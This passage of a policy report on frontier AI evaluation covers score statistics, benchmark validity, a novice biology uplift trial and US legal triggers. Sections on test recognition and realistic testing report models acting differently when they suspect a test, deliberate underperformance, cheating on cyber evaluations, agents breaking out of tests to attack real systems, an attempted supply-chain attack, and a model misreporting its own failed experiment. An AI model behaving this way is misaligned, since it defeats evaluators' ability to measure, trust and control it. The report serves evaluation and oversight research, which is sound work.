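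The definition of a pass had a larger effect. Some tasks were harmless but carried a hidden risk, such as posting a file of tweets when one tweet contained a password. An agent failed these tasks if it leaked the password, but also if it refused or couldn't work the tools. Execution failures affected about 30% of harmless tasks in English. So a pass rate of 46% doesn't mean that the agent behaved dangerously in the other 54% of cases. A regulator assessing danger would need separate counts of harmful acts, refusals and execution failures.

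Translation also caused errors. Canada's institute translated prompts into Cantonese as written in Hong Kong, then graded the answers by Canadian law. One prompt was supposed to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. To test agents, the institutes also had to translate parts of the software tools. If they changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail.

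Other choices made less difference. South Korea's institute varied the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with five runs at each setting, and found no significant change in average performance. In the chat exercise, three English runs and two Japanese runs were consistent enough that the institutes used a single run for the analysis. Behaviour can still be inconsistent when the average is stable. Seah and colleagues saw agents comply with one task and refuse a similar one for no clear reason.

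South Korea also compared models of different sizes and found that larger models were generally safer, though one large model did worse on fraud than its smaller version. Seah and colleagues could not tell whether this difference was real or the result of a mistake by the AI grader. It would be even harder to tell without human grades.

These exercises are weaker evidence on reproducibility than might be expected from the number of participants. Singapore's institute ran the main tests, and the others mostly translated, graded and analysed. Japan ran the chat tests separately in Japanese and Australia did so in Mandarin, with slightly different hosting. But no exercise had nine laboratories build the same test from a written standard. Chemistry laboratories routinely take part in a similar exercise, in which an organiser sends each of them the same sample and compares the answers. The AI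 equivalent would be to send each institute the same model and instructions. The spread of scores would show how much of the procedure the instructions had left open.

### How prompts and software change a score

The way an evaluator formats the same question can change a model's score. Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals* cites a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues, which found that small changes in prompt format moved some open models' accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. It also cites Anthropic's finding that replacing "(A)" with "(1)", or adding a space before an answer, could shift accuracy by about five points. Running more questions in the same format would not reveal these shifts. These results are old, and newer models may be less sensitive.

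The software that runs a test, known as a harness, can have a similar effect. It assembles the prompt, calls the model and extracts the answer. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a lengthy investigation that traced inconsistent results to the use of different harnesses. Differences between harnesses may also explain some of the conflicting scores reported in *Evaluation Cards*.

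Elicitation usually affects scores more than formatting does. Better scaffolding and higher token limits reveal ability the model already had, so an evaluator looking for a model's maximum should keep the higher score. A five-point difference between labelling answers "(A)" and "(1)" doesn't reveal ability in this way, so it is sensible to try several formats and report all the scores.

The choice of AI grader can also favour particular companies. The "AI Evaluation" Digest describes a benchmark called EUDAIMONIA, which grades how well 22 models avoid behaving like clingy romantic partners. A Claude model judged every violation, and Claude models came first in four of the nine categories. The rankings may be accurate, but a test with only one grader can't rule out bias towards Claude models.

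### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

A margin of error depends on what the evaluator is trying to estimate, and reports often leave that unclear. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

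Suppose an evaluator has *n* tasks and runs each one *k* times. Let B be the variance of the true success rate from task to task, and W the average variance from run to run on the same task. Then, for the average score:

- uncertainty about benchmark accuracy (variance) = W / (*n* × *k*)
- uncertainty about generalised accuracy (variance) = (B + W / *k*) / *n*

Extra runs reduce the contribution of W in both formulas, but only more tasks reduce the contribution of B.

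Evaluators commonly calculate a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's *New Report* explains that the resulting confidence interval is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. The choice between the two measures can change a conclusion, since some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

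Keller and colleagues also propose a different method, the generalised linear mixed model, which is common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. It estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, and treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. In its simplest form,

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty,

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, 27%. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers.

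They applied the method to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). The estimates of generalised accuracy were close to the simple averages but had narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, only some of which an evaluator can check.

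The method also shows where the uncertainty comes from. Models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard. In "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. In "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid, the questions were more similar in difficulty, but the answers to each one varied more between runs. An evaluator with money for more testing should therefore write new questions for "Penguins in a Table", while repeat runs would help more with "Formal Fallacies".

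On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that question writers assigned bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. This is a problem for any standard that requires "expert-level" questions, because the label may not reflect how hard they are for an AI.

### A score close to the threshold

Suppose a model completes 46% of 200 sampled hacking tasks, with one attempt at each, and the law imposes extra duties at 50%. The 95% margin of error is

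1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 200) = 0.069,

or about seven points. The interval runs from 39% to 53%, so the test doesn't show that the model is below the line. About 600 tasks would narrow the margin to four points.

The calculation assumes that the results are independent. Often they aren't, and the true interval is then wider. If results come in groups of size *m*, the evaluator should divide the number of results by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *r* is the correlation between results in the same group. The table applies this correction to the same score of 46%, with an assumed correlation of 0.5 between repeated attempts at a task and 0.3 between tasks set on the same simulated network.

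| Test | Equivalent number of independent results | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one attempt each | 200 | 39% to 53% |
| 200 tasks, five attempts each, wrongly treated as independent | 1,000 | 43% to 49% |
| 200 tasks, five attempts each, treated correctly | 333 | 41% to 51% |
| 200 tasks on 40 networks, five tasks per network | 91 | 36% to 56% |
| 600 tasks, one attempt each | 600 | 42% to 50% |

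A provider that made the mistake in the second row would appear to have shown that its model was below 50%. It could also reach that conclusion without making a mistake, by reporting benchmark accuracy, which covers only the 200 tasks in the test. With five attempts at each task, the interval for benchmark accuracy is 44% to 48%. The statement would be true, but criminals will also use the model for other tasks, so a regulator should ask for generalised accuracy.

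Related questions are easy to miss. The "AI Evaluation" Digest reports that Google DeepMind researchers found 740 near-duplicates in MMLU, a well-known general-knowledge benchmark, including 78 questions that appeared under both "clinical knowledge" and "college medicine". Another pair differed only in whether the question asked about a price ceiling or a price floor.

All of these intervals also assume that the tasks are a random sample from a larger set, but evaluators use the tasks they can find, and no formula can correct for a kind of task they left out. The agent exercise drew on seven public datasets and some new tasks from Kenya, and Seah and colleagues say that its small size makes the results hard to generalise.

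Even 600 tasks may not be enough. If the model's true success rate is 46%, the measured score will be above 46% about half the time by chance, and the interval will then cross 50%. To have an 80% chance of showing that the model is below the 50% threshold, the provider needs about 1,200 tasks. A model with a true rate of 30% would need only about 50. The number of tasks should therefore depend on how close the provider expects the model's success rate to be to the threshold. A single minimum for every test would be too low for some models and higher than necessary for others.

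The rule for interpreting the score affects how carefully providers test. Suppose a model's true rate is 54%, so it should face the extra duties. If the rule uses only the score, the model has about an 11% chance of scoring under 50% on a test of 200 tasks and about a 24% chance on a test of 50, so a provider would gain by testing less. If the rule instead requires the whole interval to be below 50%, the model's chance of avoiding the duties is under 1% on either test, and a provider with a safer model has a reason to use more tasks.

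### Statistical requirements that are ready now

A standard could impose the following requirements today, because the methods are established and an outsider can check whether the provider used them:

1. Before testing, the provider states which wider set of tasks the score is meant to represent, and how it chose the sample.
2. It fixes the number of tasks, the formula and the rule for stopping before it sees any results.
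3. It reports a 95% interval for generalised accuracy, and counts repeated attempts and related tasks as groups.
4. It may treat the model as below a threshold only if the top of the interval is below it.
5. It gives the regulator the result of every attempt at every task.
6. If an AI grades the answers, people also grade a random sample without seeing the AI's verdicts, and the provider reports errors in each direction.
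7. It runs the test with several reasonable prompt formats and reports every score.

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for the second requirement, in which evaluators register their plans in advance and justify their analysis. Its contributors include Patricia Paskov, who led the taskforce proposal, and a member of the EU's AI Office. The fifth requirement would take little extra work, since the provider already has the data, and it would let an official recalculate the interval instead of trusting it. The human check in the sixth needs a large enough sample. If people regrade 100 answers and disagree with the AI on 15, the margin of error on that 15% is about seven percentage points, which could be too wide for a model near the threshold.

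Providers are most likely to resist the fourth requirement, because realistic tasks are expensive and many tests will end without a clear answer. But a provider with only 40 independent tasks can still show that its model is below 50%, as long as the model completes no more than 13 of them. Only models near 50% need hundreds of tasks, and those models deserve the most scrutiny. If the interval includes 50%, the provider can pay for more tasks or accept the extra duties.

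The 95% figure is a convention, and choosing it is partly a political decision. A regulator that cares only about the top of the interval could use a one-sided limit. This would reduce the tasks needed in the example from 600 to about 420, but a dangerous model exactly at the threshold would be twice as likely to pass by chance. The network's best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), excludes the interpretation of results, so it leaves this kind of decision to others.

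It is too early to require mixed models. They take more expertise to use than simple averages, and NIST calls them only "one promising approach". It is also too early to require that two laboratories' scores agree within, say, five points, because nobody has measured how far competent laboratories differ when they follow the same instructions. The network could measure this by having each member test the same model under the same written protocol, without seeing the others' results.

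## Do test scores show real-world risk?

If every institute in the international network ran Brannock's hacking test and got 35%, the AI Office would know that the result is repeatable, but not how much danger the model poses to hospitals. An official has to make three inferences to get from the score to an estimate of that danger, and each needs different evidence.

1. From the score to the construct. Brannock wants to measure the ability to get from one stolen password to control of an office network. The 35% supports a claim about that ability only if the 40 simulated networks cover the main parts of the skill, and if the model's failures come from poor hacking and not from something else, such as trouble with the required answer format.
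2. From the construct to performance outside the test. Real networks have security staff, and a criminal with little training has to direct the model. Evidence on this comes from more realistic tests and from trials with people.
3. From performance to harm. This depends on how many criminals try, what they could already do without the model, and how well hospitals cope. The evidence comes from crime data, incident reports and security specialists, and testing the model cannot supply it.

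Companies' own tests mostly address the first two. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the goal is to determine whether a model has capabilities that "could increase risks" to public safety and security. Finding such capabilities does not show how much they would increase those risks.

Some invented figures show why the later inferences matter. Suppose 100 criminals a year try to seize a hospital's network, and two succeed without AI. If they all used Brannock's model and its 35% success rate in testing carried over fully, 35 would succeed. But security staff might stop four out of five of the attacks that would otherwise work, which would cut the success rate to 7%. If, in addition, only half of the criminals could get the model to perform as it did for the testers, and the rest did no better than they would without AI, between four and five would succeed.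 The same score could therefore mean 33 extra successful attacks a year, or two or three.

### How well benchmarks measure their constructs

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well academic benchmarks support the first inference. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Keyword searches and an AI model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers chose 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models, and answered 21 questions about each.

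The questions draw on several kinds of validity that psychologists developed for tests of things like personality, which nobody can observe directly. Here they are for Brannock's test:

| Kind of validity | What to check in the hacking test |
|---|---|
| Face | Whether a security specialist would agree that the tasks look like breaking into a network |
| Content | Whether the tasks cover every important part of the skill |
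| Ecological | How closely the simulated networks resemble a real hospital's |
| Predictive | Whether models that score higher also do better later, in real use |
| Convergent | Whether models that do well here also do well on other hacking tests |
| Discriminant | Whether the score reflects hacking in particular, or just how capable the model is in general |

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the last two checks and applies them to 56 benchmarks.

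Nearly every paper that Bean and colleagues reviewed had at least one weakness. Most (78%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. Just 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to measure, and fewer than a third compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

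About one benchmark in eight took its questions entirely from data that was easy to obtain, which can make scores misleading in ways that are easy to miss. Exams are a common source. For example, students sit the American mathematics exam AIME without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on those questions wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are hard for language models.

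A benchmark can also be better evidence for one claim than for another. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, generally valid as a test of that subject. But the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a high score is weaker evidence of "logical reasoning". Models do significantly worse on new questions of the same type, probably because their training data included the original questions.

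The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those from specialist journals, which may include many tests of dangerous abilities. Its percentages are approximate because the reviewers had to make difficult judgements. When two people separately coded 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review shows that evidence for the first inference is often missing, but it doesn't show that the scores are wrong, since a benchmark may still be good even if its paper doesn't justify it.

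Bean and colleagues turn their findings into eight recommendations for anyone who designs a benchmark:

- Define the construct.
- Measure only that construct.
- Choose representative tasks.
- Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
- Prepare for leaked questions.
- Use statistics to compare models.
- Analyse the errors.
- Justify the claim that the test measures the construct.

Error analysis may be the most useful of these to a regulator. In the earlier example, it would have shown that 60 of the 130 failures in Brannock's test ended at the token limit, so those 60 were not evidence that the model couldn't hack.

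### A trial with 153 novices

By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models helped beginners do the work in a real laboratory.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, then worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and gave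 them no instruction except on safety.

The five tasks were measuring liquids with a pipette, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing virus particles, and measuring RNA. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the middle three, which model the core steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
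| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who met the attendance rule | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The AI group was no more likely to complete the core tasks, but the trial was too small to show that AI made no difference. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

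Other results suggest that AI gave some help. People with AI were more likely to complete each of 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The researchers offer two explanations for the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. First, experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Second, novices may not have used the models effectively. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to analyse. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells,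 which counts against the idea that they needed to use it more. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial is good evidence that a high benchmark score in mid-2025 could overstate how much a model would help a beginner in the laboratory, but it doesn't show that the models of December 2026 are safe. Two new models came out during the trial, and many more have followed. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it didn't test experts or teams. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

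### Epoch AI's test of real work

The research group Epoch AI has compared benchmark scores with how well models do its staff's own work. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Staff also gave leading models some of their regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

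*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. They were also close on the index, at 164 and 166. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Kelly Hong tested six models, including newer versions of both. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an Epoch employee.

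An official who saw only the index would learn which models lead, but not whether they can do a particular job well enough. A single index can also hide different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would care much more about the software engineering scores.

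Hong, Burnham and Bye give further reasons why benchmark results diverge from performance at work. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade and that separate new models from old ones, instead of comparing models with people. Developers also sometimes train models for the benchmarks. In Epoch's tests, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgement. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then made the same mistake as Brannock and reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

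A model can score 65% by meeting the easier criteria and missing the hard ones, so the score doesn't mean it has done 65% of the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a human had submitted it. How much this matters for safety depends on the scenario. An unfinished attack may be useless to a beginner, but a skilled criminal might be able to finish it.

Even a test built from realistic tasks must define what it measures, because "real work" can mean different things. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks, despite its weakness in software engineering. They chose 11 fields where they expect the best AI to be most valuable, including chip design, finance and law. Epoch based its test on its own work, and neither test measures which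 model would be more useful to a criminal.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may detect signs that its situation is artificial and behave differently, for example by acting more cautiously than it would in ordinary use or by hiding an ability. Like poor elicitation, this mainly undermines reassuring results.

Some agents can learn a lot about where they are. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent in an isolated test environment to see what the agent could find out. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one human operator, and a timeline of some of the institute's research. This result doesn't show how often agents act on such knowledge.

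In Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5, described earlier, the model showed clear signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52% of samples. That share could be much higher or lower on another test. Suppose evaluators run a propensity test 1,000 times, and the model does something harmful in ten runs, or 1%. If 520 runs show signs of suspicion and all ten harmful acts fall in the other 480, the rate of harm in those 480 is about 2%, twice the overall rate. The rate in ordinary use could be higher still, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

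Evaluators can allow for this by reading transcripts, separately reporting runs with and without signs that the model suspected a test, and checking whether it behaves the same way in ordinary use. They can also decline to treat good behaviour in a test as proof of safety, as Apollo did with Claude 4.6. Even then, they can't know what the result would have been if the model had suspected nothing.

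Cheating by models is a separate problem that can inflate their capability scores. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An evaluator who counts successes achieved by cheating may credit the model with a skill it didn't use.

### Realistic tests and the UK institute's October guidance

Making a test more realistic strengthens the second inference, but it can make the test dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which the institute gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real people and systems outside their task. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It then tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered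 how it designs evaluations. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing.

The changes were necessary, but they make the test less valid. An agent with restricted internet access is less like the one a criminal would use, so a low score is less reassuring. Evaluators should report such restrictions next to the score.

The incident also gave AISI an example of harmful behaviour outside a simulation. In October it published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, an attack on a target through software or services the target relies on. AISI had already reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These are different models, so one finding doesn't confirm the other, but simulations are easier to trust when evaluators can compare them with a real incident.

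On 12 October the institute published broader guidance, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026). The UK prime minister had committed in September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and that risks now emerge earlier, during model development. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the guidance as addressing gaps that appear during training and evaluation.

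This affects the third inference, because a test can only inform later decisions. If Brannock tests its model just before release, the result can protect customers and hospitals, but it comes too late to prevent any harm from the months that Brannock's own engineers have been using the model. A risk scenario that begins with a criminal buying access omits this danger.

AISI sets out the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent and says it wants to develop them with companies and other institutes. It isn't seeking to make them mandatory but hopes the resulting best practice could inform formal standards later.

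Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had gone further in one respect, arguing that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, the structured, evidence-backed arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. A safety case would have to set out all three inferences, so a reviewer could see which one lacked support. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and accepts that it will be difficult to make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

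### What a standard can require now

A standard can't guarantee that a score predicts harm, but it can stop a provider from leaving the inferences unstated. It could require a short statement with every result that a provider uses to justify a release. Brannock's might read:

> We considered a criminal with little training who uses the model to take over a hospital's office network. The model succeeded in 35% of attempts on 40 simulated networks. People with similar training and an ordinary search engine succeeded in 3%. The networks had no security staff, and we did not test how well a novice could direct the model. Outside testers raised our previous model's score by 12 points, so we treat this result as 47%.

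The first sentence gives the risk scenario, which an official needs to judge whether the test is relevant. An auditor can check that the provider wrote the scenario before testing and that the tasks match it.

The 3% is a baseline. In the novice trial, 69% of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells, but so did 55% of the people without it. The 69% might have looked alarming without that comparison group. Fewer than a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human baseline. A standard could require at least one comparison with people who have only existing tools, and another with an earlier model.

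The fourth sentence states the test's limits. UK AISI, for example, reports that several of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet are improving, "but only in controlled, simplified environments". A standard could require a similar qualification wherever the score appears, including in the summary, because many readers will read only that.

The last sentence adds a safety margin, which changes the decision here because 35% is below Brannock's threshold of 40% and 47% is above it. The EU code already requires safety margins but leaves their size open. A standard could require providers to base the margin on how much past models' scores rose when somebody retested them with better tools or more computing power. An auditor could check that calculation, but the margin would still be a rough guide, because the next model may have more hidden ability than the last. The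 margin also has to cover more than the statistical error discussed in the previous section, because using enough tasks would shrink that error to almost nothing even if they were the wrong tasks.

These requirements needn't all involve expensive tests. UK AISI summarises advice from INESIA, which recommends starting with light testing to look for signs of a problem worth investigating in depth. A provider could run a cheap benchmark first and pay for a realistic simulation or a human trial only if the benchmark couldn't rule out the ability. This makes sense if the benchmark is more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a problem.

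### What needs more research

Nobody yet knows how to convert a benchmark score into an amount of human uplift. Researchers need both scores and outcomes for several generations of models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) is one attempt to quantify validity, but outcomes have to come from trials, which are slow and expensive. If 6.6% of novices complete the core tasks without AI, a trial would need about 640 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, and newer models would probably arrive before the trial finished. A trial that measured easier intermediate steps would need fewer people, but researchers would then have to show that progress on those steps predicts success at the whole job.

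Evaluators also need a reliable way to tell when a model has recognised a test without mentioning it, or has deliberately done badly. UK AISI has compared ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance. Until such methods are reliable, a standard can require evaluators to look for signs of either behaviour, but it can't let them treat the absence of signs as proof that neither occurred. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to declare and justify their assumptions, including this one.

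The third inference is the hardest to test because the worst harms are rare or have never happened. Researchers could use incident reports to check whether scores predict more common crimes, such as fraud and small network intrusions. They would then have to assume that the same relationship holds for an attack on a hospital or the release of a virus, and more data on fraud would not establish that.

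## What evaluation results can trigger under United States law

If an outside expert reran Brannock's hacking test and got 52%, the Commission could use that result to seek restrictions on the model in the EU. In the United States, no federal statute requires Brannock to run the test or an agency to act on the score. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, but they mostly hold a company to rules it wrote itself. American law is therefore a good place to examine the third dispute, over whether evaluation standards matter without legal force.

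### The federal centre and Executive Order 14409

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now called CAISSI, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It can tell a developer what it found, but it can't delay a release. It has no statute of its own. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft House bill that would have written the centre into law, with a director to oversee evaluations of AI systems from the US and its competitors. Until Congress passes a similar law, an administration can change the centre's name or work on its own.

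*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces a shift in federal policy to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Before that, the Trump administration had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that the president withdrew one version of an executive order amid worries that it would make American AI less competitive. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

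The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's hacking abilities with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it crosses the threshold.
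3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The agencies had to consult NIST when they designed this process. But the order doesn't list NIST among the bodies that the NSA director consults about a particular model, so the government's measurement specialists have little formal say in the decision.

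Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige the developer to do anything. The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. If Brannock's model crossed the threshold, the government could ask to see it early and Brannock could refuse. Even so, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, think the order could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

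### What is public about the voluntary framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that officials had met the deadline and were discussing next steps. The tests cover only cybersecurity, so the ability to help someone make a biological virus would not make a model a covered model.

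*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not released the framework, the metrics or the date companies would start using it. The public knows who decides and how long the government's access may last, but not how many tasks the benchmark has, what tools and token limit the model gets, or how officials treat a score close to the threshold. Developers may not know much more, because under the order, officials share assessments with them only "as appropriate".

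The announcement came weeks after AI agents had broken out of companies' tests and into other organisations' systems. These incidents showed that a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, which may be before the government gets access under the order. That access begins at most 30 days before a model goes to trusted partners. The break-outs' effect on the debate is hard to separate from that of Mythos, but they gave supporters of binding rules an example of harm before release. The main House bill introduced in July would let the government restrict a model during development.

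The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch errors.

Under the first, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors of the evaluations. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, but the Federation considers the delay manageable.

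The second would have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Outsiders currently can't tell why one bank or hospital gets early access to a powerful model and another doesn't.

Both proposals would improve the order at little cost. However, the research centres would be less independent of the government than of the developers, because they already work with the agencies whose benchmark they would assess. Neither proposal changes what a result can trigger, so Brannock would still be free to release its model even if its score were better checked.

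The White House has since gone further than the June order. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. That is hard to reconcile with the June order, which disclaims preclearance. The approach may work while developers want to stay on good terms with the White House, but a new administration could abandon it without a vote in Congress.

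### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their wording. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and put their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws therefore cover models based on the computing power used to train them, regardless of test results.

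All three are about "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The definition excludes information that is available in similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore has to ask what people could find without the model, which is a rough baseline like the one in Brannock's statement.

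The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must evaluate | Whether its models could pose a catastrophic risk, including through use inside the company | The same | The same |
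| Against whose criteria | Thresholds the developer sets | Thresholds the developer sets and describes "in detail" | Thresholds the developer sets, with an annual audit of compliance from 2028 |
| What it publishes | Its safety framework, and for each new model a summary of the risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators | The same | The same, with machine-readable summaries and a redacted audit report |
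| What follows a bad result | Whatever the framework promises | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Suppose Brannock's model is large enough for these laws to apply. Under Brannock's framework, a model that scores 40% or more on the hacking test goes only to vetted customers. If the model scores 52% and Brannock releases it to everyone, the company has broken its framework, and a state attorney general can sue. Brannock could instead raise its threshold to 60%. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but none of the laws defines an adequate justification.

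The fines are small. Because the main duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million, a first fine cannot exceed 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the maximum under the EU's AI Act is at least 3%. Bad publicity would probably cost Brannock more than the fine.

The laws also give developers a reason to be vague, because a breach of a specific promise is easier to prove. If a developer's framework promises 200 attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens, anyone with the logs can show that the developer did less, but it is much harder to prove a breach of a promise of "appropriate testing". The California legislature found that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law standardises only the topics of the reports, not the tests behind them.

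A voluntary evaluation standard can gain legal force under these laws in two ways. The first is through the framework, which must cover the developer's use of outside standards. If Brannock writes in its framework that it follows NIST's benchmark guidance and then ignores that guidance, it has failed to comply with its own framework.

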